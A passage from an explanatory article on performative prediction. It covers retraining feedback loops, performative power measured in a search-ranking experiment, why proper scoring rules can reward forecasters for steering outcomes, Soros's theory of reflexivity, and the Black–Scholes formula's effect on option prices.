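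If the service starts by promoting only jazz, taste is 0.8 and the profit is 0.3. An analyst who assumes taste will stay the same would calculate that θ = 0.8 raises the profit to 0.32. But when the service promotes jazz less, taste falls to 0.64 and the profit falls to 0.19. The next retraining lowers θ to 0.64 and the profit to 0.12. Each change looks like an improvement on the latest data but lowers the actual profit. The process ends at θ = 0, where the service promotes nothing and earns nothing, although any other choice would make a profit.

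In general, retraining in the example converges when the influence ε is below γ/β, and the stable point is the worst point when ε is above γ/(2β). For the music service, γ and β are both 1, so both happen when ε is between 0.5 and 1.

The music service is making a business decision, but the same thing can happen to a forecaster whose loss is squared error. Suppose an event has a 50% chance without any forecast, and each percentage point by which a forecast differs from 50% moves the true probability by 0.8 points in the same direction. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which is correct but has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 100% would make the event 90% likely and have an error of only 0.10.

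Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give a reason to replace it. Stability is easy to check by collecting new data and seeing whether retraining improves the fit. The same data generally can't show whether some other model would do better once deployed.

To find the optimal model, a developer can deploy slightly different models and move towards whichever does best. This works reliably if the performative risk is convex, meaning that its graph is a single valley. Miller and colleagues proved that it is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), under one further condition. Roughly, a model halfway between two others must produce data no harder to fit than a mixture of the data from both. For some simple kinds of response, the performative risk is convex however strong the influence is. One of their examples is an election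 in which forecasts of a large margin keep some voters at home.

Alternatively, the developer can first estimate how the population responds to predictions, then calculate which model would do best. This needs fewer trials, but the estimate can be hard to obtain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the developer has to record past predictions along with the outcomes, and that even this may not be enough. If every fan received a prediction of 63% and every other visitor 37%, the developer cannot tell how much of the difference in viewing came from the predictions and how much from the visitors' own tastes. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this, because similar visitors then receive different predictions.

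### Measuring the power to steer

A traffic app has more influence when more drivers use it. Hardt and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement in *Performative Power* (2022). The *performative power* of a firm is

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of the service's users, and the sum runs over every user u. The user's data are z(u) now and would be z_f(u) if the firm made the change f to its algorithm. E averages over chance, and dist measures how different the two sets of data are. Performative power is the largest average change in users' data that the firm could cause with any of the algorithm changes considered.

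Performative power limits the gains from steering. Under some conditions on the loss, a model that fits the current data has a performative risk at most ξP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power and ξ is a constant that depends on the loss. A firm with no power can therefore improve its predictions only by learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a business that has to accept the market price, and a powerful firm to one that can set it.

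In a simple economic model, a monopolist has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users would leave whichever firm made them worse off. Few large platforms have a competitor whose service is interchangeable with theirs.

Nobody can test every possible change to an algorithm, but testing one gives a minimum for P. *Performative Power* uses an estimate by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) of how a search advertisement's position affects clicks. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average.

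*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect for ordinary search results in a randomised experiment. The researchers wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged Google and Bing results before the user saw them. For each new Google search, it randomly chose to leave the page alone or make one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, and test users gave no sign of noticing it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625 of these, excluding each person's first four days in case awareness of the study affected their behaviour.

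Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it to second, a 44% drop. It lost more than half its clicks when moved to third. Whichever result the extension placed first received the most clicks on average, so each of these rankings was close to performatively stable. If a search engine learned from clicks alone, almost any ranking could appear to be right. Quality still mattered, though, because Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did there.

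The experiment is relevant to a competition case. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that, on searches where a shopping box appeared, moving the top result down one place and adding boxes and advertisements together reduced that result's clicks by 66%.

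Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% loss to estimate how much of a rival's total traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the visitors who reach the rival through search engines come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the rival is among the top two results, and that the average effect is 80% of the 66% loss. The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, is about 30%. They call this a conservative minimum, but it depends on assumed shares. The 66% is also less certain than the main result, because shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of the recorded events, or about 1,500 clicks divided among seven arrangements.

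The main result is better supported. The volunteers were not a random sample of the public, since the researchers recruited them personally, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in Britain.

The forecast horizon in this experiment is only a few seconds. The researchers kept the changes small so that one altered page wouldn't affect how people used the next. If a search engine made its results worse for months, users might learn to scroll down or switch to another service. There is a hint of this in the Commission's case, where an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the lower quality of the results.

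### The cost of influence to learning

Influence also makes it harder to learn about people who aren't in the training data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from a sample and then predict for a larger population, when either group may react to the predictions. For example, a company might test a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area.

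They derived upper limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. Part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on m/n, the fraction of the sample whose data change after the predictions. The limit approaches zero only if that fraction does, so a larger sample doesn't shrink this part if the same proportion of people react. When the influence is strong, this part also grows exponentially with the number of times the developer retrains the model on the same group.

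In the worst case, San Francisco's drivers follow the app and make its predictions come true, so the test goes well, but drivers elsewhere do the opposite and the predictions fail after the release.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. Job centres often train people predicted to be at high risk of staying unemployed, and effective training makes such a prediction self-defeating. Of 60,147 sampled people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in their records within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's error on new job seekers would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that bound, and the changed records account for 0.29.

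That limit is too loose to reassure a job centre, because a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a total error of only 0.69 on the same scale. The calculation also treats every change in the records as a reaction to predictions, since the data don't include any predictions job centres made. The researchers present the calculation only as an illustration.

Rodemann and colleagues also simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, assuming that it always led to a job. As more people received training, the limit on the model's error rose. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Their results establish the trade-off for the limit a developer can guarantee, but a model's actual error could stay far below that limit, especially if the sample and the population react alike.

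They advise keeping the original model, which learned from people who had not yet reacted to it, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react. Someone who wants to help as many job seekers as possible may reasonably accept the weaker guarantee.

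## Why scoring a forecaster can reward steering

Repeated retraining doesn't find the exaggerated predictions that score best, but a forecaster who knows the response function can calculate them. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they are based on the assumption that the forecast can't affect the outcome. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated that assumption in 1956, as Boeken and colleagues note, and most later work on scoring rules has kept it.

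### The best report under the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster publishes p and the event then has probability q. The forecaster's expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecast's inaccuracy. The second is the event's unpredictability, which is 0.25 when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If the forecaster can't affect q, the second term is constant and the best report is p = q, which is why the rule is proper. If q = f(p), the report changes both terms, and a forecaster can accept some inaccuracy to make the event more predictable.

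To find the best report, substitute f(p) for q, differentiate and set the result to zero. With f′(p) for the response slope, this gives

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p) = 0,

or

p − f(p) = −f′(p)(½ − p).

The left-hand side is the misreport, the published probability minus the real one. It is zero when the slope is zero. It is also zero for a report of 50%, because a small change in the probability there doesn't make the event more predictable. Otherwise, a steeper slope makes the misreport larger, so if the slope increased with the forecast horizon, the misreport would too. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the published probability is further from 50% than the real one, as on the video platform.

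For example, suppose gloomy forecasts make firms cut investment, and the chance of a recession is f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. The best-scoring report solves p − (0.24 + 0.2p) = −0.2(0.5 − p), which gives p = 0.233 and a 0.287 chance of a recession. The inaccuracy adds about 0.003 to the expected loss, but the unpredictability falls from 0.210 to 0.204, so the total falls to about 0.207.

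The next table keeps the honest forecast at 30% and changes only the slope. The honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.2100 in every row.

| Response slope | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability | Gap (percentage points) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 29.8% | 2.3 | 0.2095 |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 28.7% | 5.3 | 0.2073 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 10.5 | 0.2010 |
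| 0.4 | 0% | 18% | 18 | 0.1800 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 12% | 12 | 0.1200 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 6% | 6 | 0.0600 |

Once the slope reaches 0.375, the best report is 0%. The gap between forecast and outcome shrinks as the slope rises further, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely. At a slope of 0.8, a forecaster who published 0% for a hundred such events would see about six of them happen. That record looks respectable, although about thirty would have happened after honest forecasts. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster isn't steering.

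Paying an analyst by the Brier score can reward steering that calms a bank's depositors, but it can also reward starting a panic. In the earlier bank example, f(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p and the honest forecast is 12.5%. The best-scoring report is 0%, which lowers the chance of failure to 5%. For a weaker bank with f(p) = 0.25 + 0.6p, the honest forecast is 62.5%. The best-scoring report is then 100%, which raises the chance of failure to 85%.

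When a forecast is self-defeating, the forecaster moves the report towards 50% instead. If f(p) = 0.36 − 0.2p, the honest forecast is again 30%, but the best-scoring report is 32.9%, which lowers the real probability to 29.4% and so still makes the outcome slightly more predictable.

### Other scoring rules

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem is not peculiar to the Brier score. They used a standard description of proper scoring rules, in which higher scores are better and each rule corresponds to a curve G that bends upward everywhere. G(q) is an honest forecaster's expected score when the event has probability q. A forecaster who reports p when the probability is q expects

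S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g is the slope of G. This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The curve lies above all such lines, so honesty is best when q is fixed.

When q = f(p), the same differentiation as before shows that the best report satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, which gives the earlier condition. For the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, it is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)). The best report in the recession example is then about 24.8%, while the real probability is 29.0%. The misreport is only slightly smaller than under the Brier score.

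A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty alone scores best when the forecast can't affect the outcome. No such rule removes the reward for steering for every response function. To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues start with the extreme case f(p) = p, where any forecast comes true. Because G bends upward, some of these correct forecasts score better than others. They then tilt the response function very slightly, so that only one chosen forecast is still correct. A forecast that scored clearly better than the chosen one before the tilt is now slightly wrong, but its score drops so little that it still beats the correct one.

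They also show that the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. If it were, p − f(p) would be zero, so either f′(p) or g(p) would also have to be zero at that forecast. For the Brier score, g(p) is zero only at 50%. The side-road example happens to have its fixed point there, so the honest forecast of a jam is also the best-scoring one. If smooth response functions were drawn at random from a continuous range, such coincidences would have probability zero.

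"Almost never" is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that a slope of exactly zero has zero probability. That assumption excludes eclipses and most other things people forecast. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the misreport, which is negligible when the slope is negligible.

If the response function's slope is never steeper than L in either direction, the best report under the Brier score is at most L/2 from the real probability. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L. For slopes up to 0.2, these limits are 10 and about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers searched over straight-line response functions and found cases that reached the limits for every slope up to 0.5.

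The limit on how far the report can be from the honest forecast is looser, because publishing a misreport also moves the outcome. The earlier limits have to be divided by 1 − L, which makes them useless as L approaches 1. In one of the paper's examples, the response function has a slope of 0.97 up to a forecast of 80% and is flat after that. The only correct forecast is 80%, but the best report under the Brier score is 0%. That report is off by only 2.4 percentage points, because it gives the event a probability of 2.4% instead of the 80% it would have under the correct forecast.

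Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules generally also fail for forecasts of what would happen under each possible action, so making forecasts conditional does not solve the scoring problem by itself.

### Scoring rules that come close

For events with two outcomes, a designer can make the misreport as small as desired by making g(p)/g′(p) small. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential rule, g(p) = e^(Kp), where K is a constant. Then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K, so the misreport is the slope divided by K. To choose K, the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the slope.

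To keep the misreport within one percentage point for slopes up to 0.2, K has to be 20. In the recession example, the best report is then 31.25% and the real probability is 30.25%. The forecaster now overstates the probability, because honest forecasters score higher under this rule when the event is more likely.

The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting varies enormously. With K = 20, a one-point misreport is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily when the real probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Halving the permitted error doubles K and raises that ratio to nearly 500 million. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. An AI model trained on such a score might also predict much worse in the range where errors are barely penalized.

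They prove that any rule with the same accuracy guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. But the minimum variation they prove is far smaller than the exponential rule's. With slopes up to 0.2 and a permitted error of one point, that minimum is too low to rule anything out, so a rule whose stakes vary less might exist for modest goals like that one.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest limit on the error that any rule can guarantee is at least roughly proportional to the strength of that influence.

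Suppose the honest forecast for an election gives candidates A, B and C chances of 60%, 20% and 20%. Each point that the pollster moves from B to C alarms some voters into backing A, which raises A's real chance by 0.2 points and lowers B's and C's by 0.1 points each. Under the Brier score, a pollster who leaves A's figure at 60% does best by publishing 16% for B and 24% for C. These false figures raise A's chance to 60.8%, which makes the result more predictable and lowers the pollster's expected loss from 0.560 to 0.557.

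The proof shows that every scoring rule can be exploited in this way. Forecasts of three probabilities can be plotted as points in a triangle, with contour lines joining honest forecasts that have the same expected score. Where a contour is nearly straight, a small sideways misreport lowers the expected score only slightly. If the misreport also shifts the real probabilities toward values where honest forecasts score better, the forecaster gains. A designer can make the contours bend sharply in some places, but some contour must be long and gently curved. With two outcomes, forecasts lie along a single line, so there is no sideways direction.

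### How large the misreports are

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors by simulating forecasts with five possible outcomes. For each simulated world, they drew a random probability distribution for each outcome, then set the real probabilities by mixing these distributions in the proportions that the forecaster reported. They then calculated the best report under the Brier score. They generated 1,000 worlds and abandoned 52 that took over two minutes to solve.

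The average distance between the best report and the real probabilities was 0.100. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so 0.100 is equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance was below 0.042 in a quarter of the runs and above 0.138 in another quarter. The average distance from the best report to the fixed point was 0.152, equivalent to moving about eleven points.

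These errors correlated only loosely with the strength of the influence (0.31), and somewhat more with how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41). This fits the two-outcome formula, where the misreport depends on both the slope and the distance from 50%.

The simulation shows that large errors can arise without specially constructed cases, but not how large they are in practice. Its response functions were all linear, and none came from data. The influence was also strong. The reported regression lines imply an average strength of about 0.56, nearly three times the slope in the recession example. The simulated forecaster also knew the response function exactly, which few real forecasters do.

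### Choosing between honest forecasts

A forecaster who never misreports can still have a reason to steer if several different forecasts would each be correct once published. At any such fixed point p, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is. In the newspaper's bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct, and their expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An honest forecaster trying to minimize this loss would avoid 60% and have no preference between 10% and 90%.

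That tie depends on the numbers. If the lowest correct forecast were 15% instead of 10%, its loss would be 0.1275, and the forecaster would do better by publishing 90% and probably causing a run. As in the hospital example, comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal a problem.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some preference of this sort is unavoidable. Under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points never has the best score. With two outcomes, the fixed point with the best score is always the lowest or the highest.

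Exponential rules keep forecasts close to the truth, but they make the forecaster's preference among fixed points much stronger. With K = 20, an honest forecaster's expected score is almost nine million times as high for a 90% chance of a run as for a 10% chance. A designer could reverse the rule to favour the lowest fixed point, but would first have to know which outcome is better.

The forecaster can score even better if misreporting is allowed. In the original bank example, publishing 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and lowers the expected Brier loss to 0.054. The best low report, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078. So although the two honest forecasts were tied, a forecaster who maximises the score reports that a run is certain.

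### Drift, reversion and audits

An institution might hope to deter misreporting by checking on its forecasters. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds such audits to two models of influence. In the *drift* model, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation hurry to buy goods and push prices up. If the probability was p beforehand and the forecaster publishes r, it becomes αr + (1 − α)p, where α is the response slope. In the *reversion* model, extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. The new probability is

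4(r − ½)² × ½ + [1 − 4(r − ½)²] × p.

The auditor penalises the forecaster for departing from p, and the expected penalty grows with the size of the departure. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes p the best report under any strictly proper rule, in either model, unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. The penalty curve is flat close to p, so a very small misreport adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, but the forecaster still gains something from steering.

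Audits reduce the misreport. In the recession example, a case of drift with α = 0.2, the best report without audits is 23.3%. If the expected penalty equals the squared difference between the report and 30%, the best report rises to 27.5%. A penalty five times as large raises it to 29.3%.

Under reversion, the misreport changes direction. Suppose a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. The best report under the Brier score is about 68%, which leaves her real chance at 76%. The pollster understates her chance so that her supporters don't become complacent. Chan also compared the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules numerically. The logarithmic rule produced larger misreports than the other two under reversion, but no rule was consistently best under drift. This makes it hard to choose a rule without knowing how people will respond.

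Chan proposes paying the forecaster a constant amount and relying on the audit alone. With no score to improve, the forecaster reports p to avoid the penalty. But the auditor needs a good estimate of p, and someone who has one may have little need for a forecaster. Chan acknowledges this assumption and adds that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way. A constant payment also gives the forecaster no reason to find out what p is.

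Another weakness of the remedy is that p is the probability before the forecast has any effect. Under drift, p is also the fixed point, so it remains the correct probability after the forecast is published. Under reversion, p and the fixed point differ. A pollster with a constant salary and a strict auditor would publish 80%, and the candidate would then win only 69% of the time. The correct public forecast is the fixed point, about 73%.

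### Forecasts of a quantity

Steering works differently when the forecast is a number, such as next year's inflation rate. In the supermarket example, the honest forecast also scored best, because the forecast didn't affect how much sales varied. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that this result depends on the forecaster knowing how people will react.

In a simplified version of their model, inflation will be 5% unless the central bank acts, and its target is 2%. For every point by which the staff forecast exceeds the target, the bank's policy lowers inflation by half a point. A forecast of 4% therefore leads the bank to lower inflation to 4%. Now suppose the staff think the bank is equally likely to lower inflation by a full point for every point above target or not to respond at all. After a forecast of 4%, inflation will be either 3% or 5%, so the forecast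 is right on average, with a mean squared error of 1.

A forecast of 3.8% scores better. Inflation will then be 3.2% or 5%, which averages 4.1%, so the forecast is biased. But by understating inflation, the staff reduce the unpredictable response to their forecast. Inflation therefore varies less, and the mean squared error is only 0.9.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest this could help explain a puzzle about the inflation forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's staff. Looking at ten-year windows between 1980 and 2019, they found that the year-ahead forecasts were biased for long periods, in a direction that changed over time. If forecasts are good, actual inflation should rise by one point, on average, for every extra point forecast. That roughly held until the end of the 1990s, but by the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative.

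The evidence is only suggestive. Many other things affect inflation forecasts, as Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu say, and the Fed's staff start from an assumed path of interest rates instead of predicting the bank's response. Still, the model implies that a rational forecaster who minds errors in both directions equally could be persistently biased. This weakens a common inference, since economists have often treated persistent bias as a sign that forecasters are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than in the other.

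### Forecasters who take the outcome as given

The incentive to steer affects only forecasters who consider how their report changes the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game. The first player publishes a forecast p and tries to match the second player's number, q. The second tries to match the real probability, f(p). If they choose at the same time, the only equilibria are the fixed points, where p = q = f(p) and neither player can gain by changing only their own number. If the first player moves first and anticipates the second player's reply, the first player's best choice is the steering report.

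The same distinction matters when judging a forecaster against a benchmark, for example by measuring *regret*, the difference between the forecaster's total score and that of a well-informed rival. If the rival knows the probabilities that the forecaster's reports have produced and is scored on the same outcomes, steering can't help the forecaster catch up, because the rival benefits equally from a more predictable outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that average regret then approaches zero in the long run exactly when the forecaster's errors do. If the rival is instead scored on the outcomes that its own forecasts would have caused, only a forecaster who steers as well as possible can match its score.

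Forecasters who take the outcome as given can still reach a bad fixed point, but at least they don't select it for its score.

Prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, can have a similar effect. In the paper's market model, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market, because a small trader can hardly move the price and so can hardly use it to change the outcome.

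## Soros's reflexivity and feedback in markets

A market price can change the outcome it forecasts, even when no single trader can move the price. For example, a share price is partly a forecast of a company's future profits, and a company with a high share price can raise money cheaply and use it to earn more. The investor George Soros built a theory of booms and busts on this kind of feedback, which he calls *reflexivity*. He first set it out in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987, revised 2003).

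### The loop between beliefs and facts

Soros gives a more general account in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014), published in a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology* about his theory. He holds that people's thinking has a *cognitive function*, which is to understand their situation, and a *manipulative function*, which is to change it to their advantage. Reflexivity is the feedback loop that arises when people do both at once, so that the facts shape their beliefs and their beliefs shape the facts.

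Soros contrasts the statements "It is raining" and "I love you". Believing that it is raining does not affect the weather, but telling someone "I love you" may change how they behave, which may change the speaker's feelings and so whether the statement is still true.

Soros pairs reflexivity with *fallibility*, his principle that people never understand their situation perfectly. Because they act on their mistakes, the mistakes become part of the situation. He thinks this creates uncertainty that nobody can express as known probabilities.

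Soros argues that market prices can affect the *fundamentals*, meaning the profits and other facts that prices are supposed to reflect. This goes beyond the widely accepted point that investors' moods affect prices. In *The Theory of Reflexivity* (2004), the text of a 1994 speech, he complained that people usually reduced his theory to that point, which he called trite.

Soros's simplest case is a property boom. When credit is easy, buyers bid up prices, so the property that secures existing loans becomes more valuable. Fewer borrowers default, and lenders relax their standards further. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when banks used ratios such as debt to national income to judge whether countries like Brazil could repay their loans. The banks' own lending improved these ratios, which encouraged them to lend more.

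Soros thinks negative feedback usually corrects a mistaken belief before it can change the fundamentals. In the 1994 speech, he said he had been wrong to present reflexivity as a general theory, because it matters only occasionally.

### The conglomerate boom

Soros's original example was the boom in American conglomerates in the late 1960s. These companies grew by buying businesses in unrelated industries. Financial History (2026) describes how Textron began as a yarn producer, while Gulf & Western went from auto parts to the Paramount film studio. A conglomerate whose shares were expensive relative to its profits could use those shares to pay for other companies.

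An essay in The New York Review of Books explains the mechanism with an imaginary company, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a conglomerate has a million shares and earns $1 million a year, or $1 per share. Investors expect fast growth, so they pay 30 times earnings, or $30 a share. A second company also earns $1 million, but investors expect less growth and value it at only 10 times earnings, or $10 million. The conglomerate issues 333,333 new shares, worth $10 million, and exchanges them for all of the second company. The conglomerate now earns $2 million on 1,333,333 shares, or $1.50 per share.

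Earnings per share have risen by 50%, although neither business has improved. If investors treat this as the growth they expected and keep paying 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45.

To grow by 50% again on the same terms, the conglomerate has to buy a company that earns $2 million. The next target would have to earn $4 million, and the tenth $512 million. Real conglomerates also had to pursue larger and larger targets.

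Soros divides a boom and bust into stages. At first, few investors notice that earnings are rising. Once they do, their expectations push up the share price, which helps the company raise earnings further. A setback may then test the trend. If the boom survives, investors become more confident, and later setbacks no longer worry them. Expectations eventually move so far from reality that many people recognise the mistake, but they keep buying during a "twilight period". Then the trend reverses and prices crash, before recovering slightly.

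The conglomerates' fortunes reversed when Saul Steinberg's company, Leasco, tried and failed to take over Chemical Bank. (Soros recalls the target as Manufacturers Hanover in *Financial Markets* (2012), the transcript of a 2009 lecture.) Investors began to question the conglomerates' reported growth, and earnings collapsed as problems hidden by the acquisitions came to light. The president of one conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, told Soros that he no longer had an audience to play to.

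Suppose investors in the numerical example lose faith after the first purchase and pay only 10 times earnings. The share price falls from $45 to $15, and buying another company at 10 times earnings no longer raises earnings per share. But the conglomerate still earns $1.50 per share, up from $1 before the purchase. That gain came at the expense of the former owners of the duller company, who gave up a business worth $10 million for shares now worth $5 million. This fits Soros's claim that neither beliefs nor facts return to where they started.

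Economists who believe markets are efficient expect well-informed traders to prevent such a boom by selling overpriced shares. The New York Review essay reports that Soros and others knew much of the conglomerates' growth was an accounting illusion, yet continued to bid up the shares. Soros sold when he thought the boom was almost over. In the 2009 lecture, he said he rushes in to buy when he sees a bubble forming, and that doing so isn't irrational. In Biggs's account, only some of the people in a self-fulfilling prophecy have to misunderstand it, so the others can be investors like Soros who understand it.

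### Why the process need not settle

For the first purchase, the growth forecast has two fixed points. If investors expect 50% growth and pay 30 times earnings, the conglomerate makes its purchase and earnings per share grow by 50%. If they expect no growth and pay 10 times earnings, earnings per share do not grow.

But the purchase also makes the conglomerate larger, so the response function changes the next year, whereas it stayed the same in the earlier examples. Eventually no available target is large enough, and a forecast of 50% growth is wrong even if every investor believes it. In Soros's account, beliefs and fundamentals change each other in every round, and the process may never settle. He regards equilibrium, where the two match, as an extreme case.

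Whether a belief comes true can therefore depend on the forecast horizon. An analyst who predicted 50% growth for the next year might have been right because investors believed it, but a forecast of the same growth every year for a decade would have been wrong, and investors who believed it would have paid far too much.

### The economists' objections

Soros argues that when beliefs and facts depend on each other, neither can determine the other, so the outcome is uncertain. The MIT macroeconomist Robert Solow wrote in *The New Republic* that he doubted whether Soros understood simultaneous equations. The serious objection behind this remark is that mutual dependence alone doesn't make the outcome uncertain. Suppose a share always costs 10 times its earnings, and the company earns $1 per share plus 5 cents for every dollar of the share price. Only a price of $20 and earnings of $2 satisfy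 both conditions.

Even if investors don't know the second equation, as Soros can argue, the price may still settle. If they set each year's price at 10 times the previous year's earnings, the price approaches $20, just as the supermarket's predictions approached 20 jars. It would grow without limit only if each dollar of share price added 10 cents or more to earnings. Soros's argument therefore requires feedback that is strong, or that changes over time as it did for the conglomerates.

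A related objection is that economists already had the tools to describe reflexivity. *Rational expectations* means that people make no systematic errors given how the economy works, including how it responds to their expectations. This is a fixed-point condition, and it allows prices to affect fundamentals. Soros criticises the theory for assuming a single correct set of expectations, but many economic models have *multiple equilibria*, as when depositors either all trust a bank or all run from it. His criticism is stronger against models with only one equilibrium. Models with several often don't explain what moves people from one to another, which is the process Soros tries to describe.

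His description is hard to test, however. Soros accepts that nobody can predict how long a stage will last or whether a boom will survive a setback, and that negative feedback can end the process at any time. His account therefore fits a boom that collapses, continues or fades away. He thought the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 would end what he calls the "super-bubble", a decades-long expansion of credit, but credit continued to grow for another ten years.

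Soros concedes that his theory is pseudo-scientific by the strict standards of his teacher, the philosopher Karl Popper, but adds that the efficient market hypothesis is too. He defends his theory by citing his record as an investor. That is weak evidence, because a good investor can succeed with a vague theory, and many investors with other theories have also become rich. He says his approach worked in public markets but not in private companies.

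Some of Soros's claims are easier to check. He expects booms that depend on borrowing or on issuing shares to rise slowly and collapse quickly, because falling prices force indebted investors to sell. In currency markets, he expects rises and falls to look alike. He has said that his theory and the efficient market hypothesis cannot both be valid, but both could be wrong, so evidence against efficient markets would not be enough to support his theory.

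The special issue included responses from 18 scholars, according to INET Oxford, a research institute. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, agree with Soros that economists were wrong to assume away the kind of fallibility he describes. But they argue that mathematical models can include it and still be tested empirically. This answers the complaint about testing better than Soros does, because it gives economists something to estimate, though Frydman and Goldberg are defending their own approach more than his boom-and-bust stages.

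Beinhocker (2013) also agreed with Soros in rejecting the view that the economy is a machine and people are detached, rational analysts of it. But he disagreed with Soros's proposal that social scientists adopt different methods and standards from natural scientists because their subjects think. Beinhocker replied that human and non-human complex systems have much in common, and that reflexivity may not be unique to human society. Soros largely accepted this in a postscript, where he wrote that his proposal could do more harm than good in the long term.

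### The formula that traders made true

Option prices provide a test of whether a theory changed a market. An *option* gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, by a certain date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Its inputs, such as the asset's current price and the interest rate, are easy to look up, except for volatility, which is how much the asset's price will fluctuate.

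The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied what happened next on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened the same year. In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), they report that the formula fitted prices poorly at first. Traders then began to use it, and some carried printed sheets of its prices onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the formula's values and sold those priced above, which moved prices towards those values. By the 1980s, the fit was close. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, call this the canonical demonstration of a model that became true through its use.

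One way to check the fit is to put an option's actual price into the formula and solve for the volatility. Options on the same asset with the same expiry date should give the same answer, whatever their strike prices, because the asset has only one volatility. Options on American share indexes roughly did until October 1987, when share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the formula implies.

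The improvement before 1987 has more than one possible explanation. Trading became cheaper and easier over the same period, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic whether or not anyone used it. MacKenzie and Millo accept this as part of the reason. The formula may also have been a good estimate of what options were worth, in which case competition would eventually have moved prices toward it. There was no similar exchange without the formula to compare with Chicago.

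The cause of the worse fit after 1987 is also open to dispute. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly, and traders may have learned from the crash that they don't. But the theory behind the formula may also have contributed to the crash. Many large investors had bought *portfolio insurance*, a strategy based on option theory that required them to sell as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, which required more sales. MacKenzie calls it *counterperformativity* when using a model makes the world less like the model. If portfolio insurance caused much of the crash, traders' use of option theory first improved the formula's fit and later worsened it, but economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed.

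### How much trading sets off more trading

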